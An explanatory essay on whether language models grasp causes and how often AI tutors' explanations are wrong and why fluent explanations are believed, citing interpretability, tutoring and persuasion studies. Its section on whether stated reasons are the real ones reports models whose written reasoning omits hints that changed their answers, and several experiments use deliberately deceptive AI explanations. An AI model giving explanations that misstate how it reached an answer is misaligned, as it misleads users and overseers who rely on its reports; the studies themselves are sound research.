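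This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The study covers two tasks, which also differ in how many changes were available and how much people have written about them. An explanation counted as correct if the named measurement moved the right way, which could happen by coincidence. In a side experiment that varied how many past rounds the model could see, the average success rate never exceeded 33%, which is hard to reconcile with the 72% in the main result. The ACED experiment is better evidence that advice that works can come with a wrong explanation, because its researchers knew the true cause in every case.

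### Looking inside

Researchers can also look for a representation of the world in a model's internal activity. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. The researchers could still read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity as if a piece had changed colour, the model began to predict moves that were legal on the altered board. By the interventionist test, the model's internal representation of the board was a cause of its predictions.

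When Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activated a representation of Texas and then arrived at Austin. When they replaced that representation with one of California, the answer changed to Sacramento. The answer would not have changed in this way if the model had only memorised a link between "Dallas" and "Austin".

However, a model can predict very well from a wrong picture of the world. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained models on directions for taxi rides in New York. The models gave valid directions almost every time, but when the researchers reconstructed the street map that the directions implied, it included streets that could not exist. The models also performed badly on detours. This illustrates missing causal grounding, because the error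 stayed hidden until conditions changed. The Othello and taxi models were both small and trained on a single task, so they show what can happen but not how often it happens in a chatbot.

Models seem to have some metacognition. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer questions about people by default, and that recognising a name switches this default off. When the researchers switched it off artificially, the model answered that Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, was a chess player. Kalai and colleagues' safeguard of answering twice also raised scores, which it could not have done if disagreement between a model's answers were unrelated to error.

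These signals are crude, though. Anthropic suggests that a model may fabricate an answer when it recognises a name but knows little else about the person. If the same is true of technical terms, a student who asks a difficult question about a well-known drug may get a confident answer just because the model recognises the drug's name.

### What the proofs of 2026 tell us

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

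The proof is strong evidence against the view that models only echo surface patterns. There was no existing proof to copy, and the check would have failed if any step in the 17 million lines had been invalid. Alpöge guided the approach, so not every idea was Claude's, but guidance alone could not have got a valid proof from a model that only echoed patterns. Claude wrote its part one token at a time, as it writes everything, so the description of text generation as a walk is compatible with some of the hardest reasoning anyone has done.

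A mathematical proof is a deduction from axioms, so a computer can check it without any knowledge of the physical world. Nobody can deduce from axioms whether heparin separates from protamine, so someone had to mix the two and observe the result. When a model writes a proof in the proof assistant Lean, the software also checks each step immediately, whereas there is usually no such check when a model explains a drug to a student. Lean checks only the formal proof, so a plain-English account of why the proof works could still be wrong.

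Skill in deduction helps with causal subjects once the causes are known. A model that has the right laws of motion and starting conditions can work out where a ball will land, and what would change if the ball were heavier. If the model starts from a false cause, it will reason carefully to a false conclusion.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

We could more easily judge whether a model understands a cause if its written reasoning showed how it reached the answer. Claude's story about carrying the 1 was an early sign that we can't assume it does. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) measured the problem by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the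 hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

Both models Anthropic tested are now well behind the best ones, and a planted hint is an unusual situation. But Mayne and colleagues studied ordinary explanations from newer models, and the scores were also low. So the problem also appears in newer models, although the two studies measure different things and we can't infer a trend from them.

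An idea can be active inside a model and appear in its explanation without having had much effect on its answer. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) examined several measures of how well the ideas in a model's explanation match those active inside it. It compared them with a causal measure, based on intervening in the model and seeing how its answer changed. In five small open models, the average correlations between the two kinds of measure were only about 0 to 0.2.

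A student who asks a model how it reached an answer gets another piece of text to check. Even when the explanation describes a sound method, it is weak evidence that the model used that method, and so weak evidence that the model will get the next problem right.

### What to expect in different subjects

Students can expect the best-grounded explanations in mathematics and programming, where a model can deduce the answer and a computer can often check it. The prose accompanying a correct proof or program deserves a little more caution than the proof or program itself.

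Explanations of standard textbook mechanisms are probably the next safest, because a current model will usually repeat the true cause. For many students, a correct explanation is enough, whether or not the model understands it. Besides rare causes and common myths, the main risk is a "what if?" question about a case the textbooks don't cover.

In practical work, a model's explanations are more reliable when more of the system is visible. If a student shows a model the error messages from a program or the readings from a training run, its diagnosis has a good chance of being right, though the fix it suggests may not work. Explanations are least trustworthy when the cause is hidden and only an experiment could reveal it, as in much of medicine, biology and economics, or when a student asks why their own experiment failed. If the experiment starts working after the student follows a model's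 suggestion, the student has a good reason to keep the change, but a much weaker reason to believe the model's explanation of why it worked.

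## How often AI tutors explain things wrongly

Studies of AI tutors report error rates from about 2% to more than 50%. The tutors used different models, but the studies also counted different things, so comparing the rates by date would not show how fast tutors are improving.

### Feedback on a statistics exam

In January 2024, 70 students on an introductory statistics course in Munich took a mock exam online and received written feedback on each answer from the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The software gave the model the instructors' solutions along with each student's answer, so the model didn't have to solve anything itself. Even so, *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) reports errors in 167 of the 2,389 pieces of feedback, or 7%. Only 13 of the 38 tasks were free of errors, and the average student received two or three flawed comments.

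About 11% of comments on wrong answers contained an error, compared with less than 3% of comments on right ones, so the students who most needed help got the worst feedback. This makes sense, because the model could respond to a right answer by repeating the solution, but for a wrong answer it had to work out what the student had done wrong. Two tasks accounted for 64 of the 167 errors. In one, the exam had introduced a new table of data, but the model kept using the old one and told students that their numbers were wrong.

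The researchers counted anything that might confuse a first-year student, including mistranslated words, so fewer than 7% of the comments contained a false explanation.

### Obvious errors and convincing errors

Herklotz and colleagues distinguish errors that students can easily spot from well-written explanations of something false. One exam question gave a coefficient of 0.3021 linking household income to holiday spending. Ten students correctly wrote that each extra euro of income went with 0.3021 euros more spending. The feedback marked them wrong, apparently because the instructors' solution said "30 cents". Most students would see that the two amounts are the same and feel annoyed, though a student who was already unsure might be misled.

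Six of the convincing errors were comments on correlation that described both the Pearson and the Spearman coefficient as measures for continuous variables, implying that Spearman's could not be used for anything else. But Spearman's coefficient works on ranks, so it also suits ordinal data, such as survey answers that run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A student who has just learned the two names has no reason to doubt the comments, and might rule out the right method in the real exam.

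The researchers expect convincing errors to do more lasting damage. They did not test whether students noticed either kind of error, and they did not report a total for each.

### Counting comments or conversations

*GenAI and the Mirage of Personalised Learning for All* (2025) reports a trial of SmartTest, a chatbot that Alimardani and Jane built to discuss criminal law questions with students and give hints when they went wrong. The trial took place at the University of Wollongong in Australia in late 2023, in five rounds of 26 to 43 students. SmartTest ran on the same version of GPT-4 as the Munich exam and also had the teachers' answer guides.

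The University of Wollongong's *Researchers created a chatbot to help teach a university law class* reports on five rounds of student conversations with the chatbot. In three rounds, students worked on problem scenarios, such as whether the accused in a short story was guilty of theft, and between 40% and 54% of the conversations contained inaccurate, misleading or incorrect feedback. In the other two rounds, which used short questions such as the maximum sentencing discount for a guilty plea, the rate was between 6% and 27%.

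These figures look far worse than Munich's 7%, but one bad message is enough to make a whole conversation count as faulty. Suppose each message has a 7% chance of containing an error, whatever happens in the others. The chance of at least one error in ten messages is then:

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52

Real errors cluster, as they did in Munich, so this is not an estimate for SmartTest. But a tutor could have a low error rate per message and still mislead students in half of its conversations. Task difficulty also matters, since SmartTest did much better on short questions than on scenarios when the researchers counted both by conversation.

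The researchers later replayed exchanges in which SmartTest had given poor feedback, using six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.5. The newer models were not consistently better. This is surprising because SmartTest's answers varied even under identical conditions, so rerunning the old model should have fixed some failures by chance. But replaying failures doesn't show how the newer models would have done in ordinary conversations, and all six are now well out of date.

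### More recent tutors

*EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on tutors in everyday use. It covers 900 conversations, held between February 2025 and July 2026, with 35 chatbots that college teachers had set up with written instructions. When the researchers exported the data, most of the chatbots ran on Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.6, and the rest ran on GPT models, mainly GPT-5.4. Earlier conversations may have used older models.

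AI tutors gave false, made-up or miscalculated information, or marked answers wrongly, in 10.1% of the conversations. In 53.8%, they skipped a step that the teacher had asked for, such as a closing summary. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of the labelling, after its labels closely matched human ones on a sample of 45 conversations. It may still have missed convincing errors, so 10.1% may be too low.

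The team then added instructions to ten of the chatbots, including one to claim only what the evidence supported and to admit uncertainty. They asked 200 college students to act as users, half with the original chatbots and half with the modified ones. Incorrect content appeared in 10.3% of conversations with the original chatbots and 2.1% with the modified ones. The modified chatbots were also somewhat more likely to give away the answer before the student had tried the problem (9.8% against 6.0%).

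In *SafeTutors*, Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026) wrote maths, physics and chemistry questions meant to provoke bad teaching. One of their 11 categories of harm, inaccurate content, includes "misleading scientific explanation", such as wrong causal mechanisms, incorrect models, inaccurate terms and simplifications that break a key principle. The category also covers invented facts, distorted history and one-sided claims.

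GPT-5-mini failed 4% to 12% of single questions in this category, depending on the subject, while ten older open models failed 14% to 93%. In longer conversations, GPT-5-mini failed at most 6% of the time. The single-question rates include more than errors, because the judging instructions also counted a reply as a failure if it gave the answer without guidance or sounded dismissive. GPT-5-mini was far better at getting facts right than at teaching, failing about 90% of the longer conversations that tested whether it encouraged students to trust it too much or depend on it.

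Voice tutors have done worse. In December 2025, 23 German children aged 9 to 13 used Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio while learning Scratch, a programming language made of blocks that snap together. The model could see their screens and talk to them. *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler, 2026) analysed the model's 1,170 replies about the tasks and found a central factual error in 17.0%. Another 19.1% were imprecise or left out something important. Almost all of the replies, 97.9%, sounded natural, so the children could not have told from the way the tutor spoke which ones were wrong. The paper cites an earlier study in which 28.6% of the feedback from a GPT-4o voice tutor was incorrect.

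Few of these studies compare AI tutors with human ones, who also make mistakes. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), a small study of computer science students, participants reported five mistakes by human tutors and five by AI tutors. One AI tutor accepted a description that got a program's meaning backwards, and the student noticed only after seeing the model answers. A human tutor marked a correct answer wrong but quickly realised the mistake. Ten reported mistakes are too few to show which kind of tutor is more accurate.

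### Right answers with wrong explanations

Most benchmarks mark only the final answer, as the checking programs used in training usually do. One task in the Munich exam asked students to predict a household's holiday spending from its income and whether it had children. The variable for children was 1 for yes and 0 for no, but in 30 cases the feedback treated it as the number of children. One comment gave this calculation:

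259.02195 + 0.27891 × 2700 − 66.71902 × 2 = 945.3599

The left side comes to about 878.64. Multiplying by 1 instead of 2 gives 945.36, the correct prediction, which the model had probably copied from the instructors' solution. A program that checked only the final number would give this comment full marks, but a student who followed the working would wrongly learn that each additional child lowers the prediction by 67 euros.

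Final answers reveal even less about whether a tutor can diagnose a student's mistake. Suppose one child answers 26 to 52 − 38 because she took the smaller digit from the larger in each column, and another answers 24 because he borrowed a ten but forgot to take it off the 5. A tutor that knows the answer is 14 can tell both children they are wrong, but they need different explanations. Diagnosing a mistake means explaining what caused the child's answer, and the evidence for that is in the child's working.

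*Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026) tested four commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.5 Instant, on records of tutoring conversations. The models recognised that the student had made a mistake 91.5% to 100% of the time, but correctly located it only 72.5% to 78% of the time. An automatic judge scored the replies, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain, but the gap was large for all four models.

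AI tutors can have difficulty noticing a mistake when nobody points it out. In the Scratch lessons, the tutor gave 603 replies when there was an error to address, and it missed the error in 61.5% of them. It told one child that some blocks were nested correctly when they weren't. Before the lessons, an adult had tested the tutor by planting typical errors in programs and describing what went wrong, and the tutor missed the error in only 15.7% of such replies. The children said much less than the adult, and their most common reply was "yes". Jacobs and colleagues could not tell whether the tutor had misread the screen, misheard the children or failed in some other way. An unresolved error could also be counted several times, so the tutor did not necessarily miss 61.5% of the separate errors.

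A tutor can also mark correct work as wrong. Liu and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that rejects a valid proof because it differs from the model answer. Both this error and praise for wrong answers occurred in fewer than 10% of the conversations they studied, but many of the chatbots provided information or helped with tasks, so they had little student work to judge.

*Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) checks separately for false statements about the student's work, those about the task, and those in the tutor's own feedback. A model that is better at math should make fewer errors in its own solutions, but it could still misread what the student wrote.

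### What changes as errors become rarer

None of these studies measured how often the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, explain school or university material wrongly. *StudentBench* (September 2026) gives an indirect figure for AI tutors preparing students for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school. Students could press a button to dispute the marked answer to a practice question, and they did so for 2.4% of the maths questions and 0.5% of the verbal ones. The students were probably wrong in some of these disputes, and they could not dispute errors they hadn't noticed.

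Error rates have probably fallen since GPT-4, although no study has tested old and new models on the same lessons. The remaining errors may also be harder for people to notice, because training penalises only the errors that raters and checking programs catch.

Suppose an older tutor makes seven errors in every 100 comments, four obvious and three convincing, and a newer one makes two, both convincing. The student meets fewer convincing errors with the newer tutor, but no longer sees the obvious ones, which were a useful warning that the tutor makes mistakes.

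No study described so far shows that this has happened. The Munich researchers examined only one model, and Liu and colleagues did not record how convincing the remaining errors were. The closest evidence comes from Wen and colleagues, who found that people accepted more of a model's wrong answers after it had been trained on approval, but flaws in that experiment make it a poor guide to current tutors. Researchers could test this by having an older and a newer model teach the same lessons and asking students to find the errors in both.

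## Why fluent explanations are believed

A student who cannot check an explanation still has to decide how much to believe it. Often the student has only the explanation itself to go on, including how clear it is and how confidently it is worded. Long before AI chatbots were available, psychologists showed that people rely on such cues.

### Ease, confidence and the feeling of understanding

In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" and asked whether each was true. Some were printed in colours that were easy to read against a white background, and others in colours that were harder to read. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, but the harder ones only at chance. The colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true, so people seem to have taken ease of reading, a simple form of processing fluency, as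 a sign of truth. However, these statements were bare facts, and an explanation gives a reader much more information to judge.

People also take confidence as a sign of knowledge, a tendency psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Paul Price and Eric Stone (2004) asked people to compare two invented financial advisers who estimated the chances that various shares would rise. One adviser's confidence matched the results, and the other's was too high. People tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to think he or she knew more.

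Simply giving a reason can also be persuasive. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues in which people were more willing to grant a request that came with a reason, even a trivial one. Trivial reasons worked only for small favours, which suggests that people pay more attention when something is at stake.

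Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write out step by step how each one worked. Afterwards, people lowered their ratings. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth, and found that it was stronger for how things work than for facts, procedures or the plots of films. The experiment shows that trying to produce an explanation exposes the illusion, but a student with a finished explanation on the screen has little reason to try. It does not show that reading an explanation creates the illusion, because the participants were overrating knowledge they already had.

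Shana Carpenter and colleagues (2013) filmed an instructor giving the same short explanation of a scientific concept in two ways. In one video she stood upright, kept eye contact and spoke fluently without notes. In the other she slumped, looked away and read haltingly. The fluent delivery made students expect to remember more, but they remembered no more than students who saw the halting version. In a second experiment, students could study a written script after watching, and those who had seen the fluent video did not spend significantly less time on it. So an inflated sense of learning does not always make students work less.

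### Why the cue fails with AI

These habits are reasonable, because people who explain a subject clearly and without hesitation have usually studied it, and people who are guessing tend to be vague. Fluency is a useful cue to the extent that right explanations read well more often than wrong ones do.

Suppose 70% of the explanations a student meets are right. Suppose also that 95% of the right ones read well, compared with 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 explanations, 665 are right and read well, and 120 are wrong and read well. If an explanation reads well, the chance that it is right is therefore:

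665 / (665 + 120) ≈ 0.85

A badly written explanation has only about a 16% chance of being right, so a student who judges explanations by the quality of their prose will do quite well.

Now suppose that 95% of the wrong explanations read well too. That makes 285 wrong ones that read well, and the chance becomes:

665 / (665 + 285) = 0.70

This is where the student started, so reading well has added no information. The general rule, known as Bayes' rule, is easiest to see in odds:

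odds of being right if it reads well = odds beforehand × P(reads well | right) / P(reads well | wrong)

The fraction at the end is about 2.4 in the first case and 1 in the second. It could fall below 1 if right answers came with honest hedges and wrong ones did not, and good prose would then be weak evidence that an answer was wrong. A student who learned to trust good prose in the first case would still feel 85% sure of well-written answers in the second, which is 15 points too high.

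Almost all of the voice tutor's replies in the Scratch lessons sounded natural, including the wrong ones. Even if every unnatural reply had been wrong, a natural one would have had only an 85% chance of being free of central errors, compared with 83% for all replies. Better models do not make fluency a useful sign of correctness either. If a model is right 95% of the time, a student can reasonably be 95% sure of its answers, but the reason is the model's record, not how the answers read.

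### Comparing explanations with bare answers

Researchers test what an explanation adds by showing some people an AI's answer alone and others the same answer with an explanation. The wording of an explanation can change trust even when the answer stays the same. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025), people who read a model's ordinary explanations overestimated how likely its answers were to be right. The study also found the effect noted earlier, that longer explanations produce unearned confidence. People may take length as a sign that the writer knows a lot. Fluency is probably not the cause, since long texts take more effort to read.

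Danry and colleagues tested the effect of an AI system's explanation separately from the effect of its answer. In their experiment, 589 people made 11,780 judgements of news headlines. They rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from the AI system, and could then revise their rating. Some people saw only a label, true or false, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Some of the feedback was deliberately wrong.

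A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. The label alone therefore accounted for about 70% of the total effect.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest that false claims may be more novel or emotional. Another possible reason is that people who already lean towards the truth have less room to change their ratings when the AI agrees with them. The researchers had not registered this comparison in advance, so it deserves less weight than the one between explanations and labels.

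Some of the deceptive explanations were logically invalid: they seemed to support the label but did not. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), the team's own summary, reports that these changed beliefs less. Readers therefore responded to the explanations' content as well as their tone.

A valid argument can start from a false premise. Danry and colleagues imagine a chatbot that blames vaccine production for climate change because freeze-drying and chromatography give off carbon monoxide. Vaccine makers do use both processes, but there is no evidence that these cause significant greenhouse gas emissions. A reader would need to know something about the emissions to spot the mistake. Similarly, a student would need to know something about protamine to spot the mistake in the claim that it binds reversibly, because the claim contains no gap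 in logic.

People who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether someone questions a first intuition, were not significantly less affected by the wrong feedback. Some people who were confident in their own knowledge were more influenced by the misleading explanations, according to MIT Media Lab. However, the researchers had filtered the explanations for quality, so the experiment measures the effect of high-quality deceptive explanations, and ordinary mistakes may be less convincing.

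More persuasive wording is not necessarily more harmful. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict outcomes for individuals, such as whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, and three-quarters also saw an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive wording.

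The explanations made people follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Accuracy did not change significantly as the wording became more persuasive, although Marusich and colleagues had predicted more mistakes. In further analysis, persuasive wording seemed to make it harder for people to tell right predictions from wrong ones. Participants also found out after each case whether their choice had been correct, which gave them a chance to learn how far to trust the AI, but a student who asks a chatbot about heparin rarely gets this feedback.

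### Readers who cannot solve the problem themselves

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges to people who had finished high school. Much like a student with a difficult question, the participants knew the basics but usually could not solve the problems. Each problem came with an answer from DeepSeek R1, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for correctly judging whether the answer was right.

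One group saw only the answer. A second also saw the reasoning trace, the text that the model writes before it answers, and a third saw a summary of that trace. A fourth saw a post-hoc explanation, written afterwards to argue that the answer was right. (A further group saw arguments on both sides, as a possible remedy.)

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
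| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and post-hoc explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, all three kinds of explanation led people to accept more right answers, but none changed the acceptance of wrong answers by more than a few percentage points. Each group had 25 people who judged four wrong answers each, so the rise from 54.2% to 58.0% comes to about four judgements and could easily be chance. The researchers conclude that traces and post-hoc explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are right, but their figures support a weaker claim.

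People accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found the reasoning trace helpful, and 35.6% of the time when they found it unhelpful. Yet their judgements were less accurate when they found the trace helpful (55.8% correct, compared with 66.7%). A feeling of understanding was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. In some cases the cause may run the other way, since someone who has already decided that an answer is right may rate its trace as more helpful.

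People also rated the post-hoc explanations as the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, finding 83.0% of them helpful compared with 56.5% of the traces. Yet a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the post-hoc explanations and played no part in reaching the answers. This looks like an illusion of explanatory depth about the AI itself, because people felt they understood its reasoning after reading a text that was not a record of it.

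*Explaining Too Much*, another experiment on reasoning traces, links this kind of feeling to fluency. Summaries of the traces raised trust and made the exchange more pleasant, but people performed no better than with the answer alone. Long raw traces from an open model made them perform worse. People overestimated their performance, and the effect of traces on overestimation was mediated by how pleasant they found the exchange, not by how much they trusted the AI. We would expect this if people mistook ease for success. But people overestimated themselves even when they saw no trace, so explanations cannot be the only cause.

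### Explanations that readers can test

Explanations can also help people catch an AI's mistakes. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Ruth Cohen and colleagues. In one, 80 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam, with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5% of the questions right. Those who also saw explanations by a language model got 72.5% right and recovered from 47.5% of the AI's errors.

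The result was different for visual puzzles. Cohen's team had 27 people answer each puzzle alone, then again after seeing the AI's answer, and once more after seeing an explanation. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% with the answer and 48.8% with the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after they saw the answer, but rose after they saw the explanation.

In a separate puzzle experiment, people with written explanations recovered from only 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the AI's estimate of its chance of being right. Each group had only about 20 people, and the differences in recovery between the groups were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). Cohen's team originally called their paper "The Persuasion Paradox", but in August 2026 they dropped that title and concluded that no single kind of support works for every task.

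SmarterArticles suggests that the difference comes from how easily readers can test an explanation. Readers who are told that an argument in a logic question confuses correlation with cause can reread the argument and check. A description of a visual pattern is harder to check against the picture, so people may notice only that it sounds like reasoning. This is only a plausible guess, because the experiments also used different models and styles of explanation.

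If it is right, the danger is smaller for a line of algebra than for the claim about protamine, because a student can check the algebra by hand.

### The report that explanations suppress useful overrides

In September, *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reported a new field experiment by Jacqueline Lane, Léonard Boussioux and colleagues in which AI explanations discouraged people from rejecting bad advice. The researchers' conclusions have changed over several versions of their paper.

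In one study, 228 people screened 48 entries to a global health competition run by MIT Solve, which funds social projects. They made some decisions without AI, some with a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail the entry, and some with the same recommendation and a written rationale. An override is a decision against the recommendation, and it is productive when the recommendation was wrong.

An early version of *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) found that rationales made people follow the AI 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria, but made no significant difference on objective ones. This pattern held for experts as well as for others. It fits the idea that explanations influence readers most when they cannot check them against the facts.

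In the same version, when the AI recommended failing an entry on objective grounds, people who clicked around more were more likely to override it, especially if they had seen a rationale. Lane and colleagues took this as a sign of greater scrutiny. A conference paper on the experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covered 3,002 decisions and found that both kinds of AI help led to better screening than people managed alone, but that the rationales brought no further improvement.

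The 2026 abstract, which the research group TECHNIS published for a webinar in November, is more critical. It compares people's decisions with those of independent experts and finds that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without rationales. People who were given rationales too readily followed advice to reject an entry, so they rejected more entries that the experts would have passed. According to the abstract, rationales "suppress productive overrides by substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

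The earlier and later findings about overrides can both be true, since people who look more closely may override more often even if rationales reduce useful overrides overall. But the change of emphasis is a reason for caution. The most consistent result is that explanations increased compliance without improving decisions more than a recommendation alone did. The screeners were also judging promise, where a "wrong" recommendation is one that experts disagreed with, whereas a question about protamine has a definite answer.

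### False lessons from correct advice

All these experiments measure how often people accept a wrong answer or make a bad decision. They would miss a student who learned the faulty calculation from the Munich feedback, because the feedback's final prediction was correct. *Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024) tested for this kind of harm with 160 people who learned to tell Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian architecture apart. Some had no help, some saw an AI's advice alone, and others saw the advice with either correct or incorrect explanations.

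People who saw incorrect explanations alongside correct advice were later worse at classifying buildings by style on their own, and at explaining how to recognise the styles.

The incorrect explanations also hurt performance while people still had the AI's help. Some people may have doubted correct advice because its explanation seemed odd, which would mean they did not believe everything they read. Even so, they ended up with worse methods for doing the task.

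The experiment shows that the harm can continue after the AI's help ends, but not for how long. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which false information kept affecting people's reasoning even after it was corrected. If AI explanations work the same way, telling a student that an explanation was wrong may not fully undo its effect.

### Teachers and textbooks use the same cues

The psychology behind this is not unique to AI. The fluent lecturer in Carpenter's experiment was human, publishers pay editors to make textbooks read well, and teachers also give confident explanations that turn out to be wrong. The experiments with AI do not show that a chatbot misleads students more than a mistaken teacher does, since they mostly compare AI explanations with AI answers given without explanations.

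A person needs some knowledge to write a clear page on how protamine works, and reviewers have usually checked a textbook as well. Fluency is therefore a sign, though an imperfect one, of knowledge and review. But a language model can write an equally clear page whether or not it has the mechanism right.

The amount of information in an explanation also affects whether people believe it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in which AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. The advantage seemed to come from supplying more information, faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that was limited to human speed and human-length messages. The experiments tested persuasion, not teaching, but a student who doubts a chatbot's explanation and asks for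 more can get another page of supporting detail within seconds, and that detail may be no better founded than the original claim.

Mistakes in textbooks are also easier to correct. Thousands of students and teachers may read the same page, so someone is likely to notice an error and report it to the publisher. A chatbot writes a new explanation for each student, and often nobody else reads it.

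## Why people leave AI answers unchecked

Checking an AI's answer takes time, and most answers are right. A student who skips a check may be careless, or may have judged, perhaps correctly, that checking wasn't worth the time.

### When a check pays

A check is worth making when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the loss if nobody catches it, and c is the effort checking takes.

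In an invented example, an AI's answers about drugs are wrong 10% of the time, and each error that goes unnoticed causes 30 minutes of confusion later. A pharmacist can check an answer in two minutes and would spot 80% of errors. Her check saves 0.1 × 0.8 × 30 = 2.4 minutes on average, which is more than it takes. A first-year student needs five minutes to find and understand a source, and would spot only 30% of errors. His check saves 0.9 minutes on average, which is less than it takes. Checking would save him time overall only if more than about 56% of the answers were wrong, compared with about 8% for the pharmacist.

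If a better model cuts the error rate to 2%, the pharmacist's check saves only 0.48 minutes, so she stops checking too. With the old model, she saw ten errors in every 100 answers and caught eight. Now she sees two and catches neither, so she still believes two false answers per 100, though she spends 200 fewer minutes checking.

People have to guess these quantities and can guess wrong. Fluent wording can make p seem lower than it is. The Leicester students may also have thought L was small, because a tutor would review their work before they left.

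The formula leaves out what a learner gains from the checking itself. A student who looks up how protamine binds to heparin learns some pharmacology even if the AI was right. If that is worth B minutes to him, he should check when:

p × d × L + B > c

For the student above, B only has to exceed 4.1 minutes. The pharmacist already knows the material, so her B is close to zero. Beginners therefore have the weakest reason to check for errors but the strongest reason to check in order to learn. The learning comes later, though, and is easy to overlook when an assignment is due.

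### Puzzles with a chatbot that was often wrong

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The paper contrasts this with cognitive offloading, in which people hand over one part of a task but stay in charge of the reasoning, as when they use a calculator.

Three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Anyone who adds up the prices can catch the mistake in seconds.

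Participants could ask a chatbot, GPT-4o, for help as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short rationale each time. The first study had 359 participants in a laboratory, a third of them without the chatbot. The third study tested 450 people online to see whether money and feedback would make them more careful. Half of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right.

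| Puzzles answered correctly | Without AI | AI set to be right | AI set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third study, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third study, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first study, accuracy was about 25 points higher with a correct AI and about 15 points lower with a faulty one. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) describes these as the effects of consulting the AI, but the averages include the many puzzles for which people never opened the chatbot, so the effect on those who opened it was probably larger. In the second study, people who used the AI at least twice and had no time limit got 80.0% of the puzzles right when it was correct and 20.4% when it was wrong.

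Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%. Those who happened to receive more faulty answers from it were not significantly less confident.

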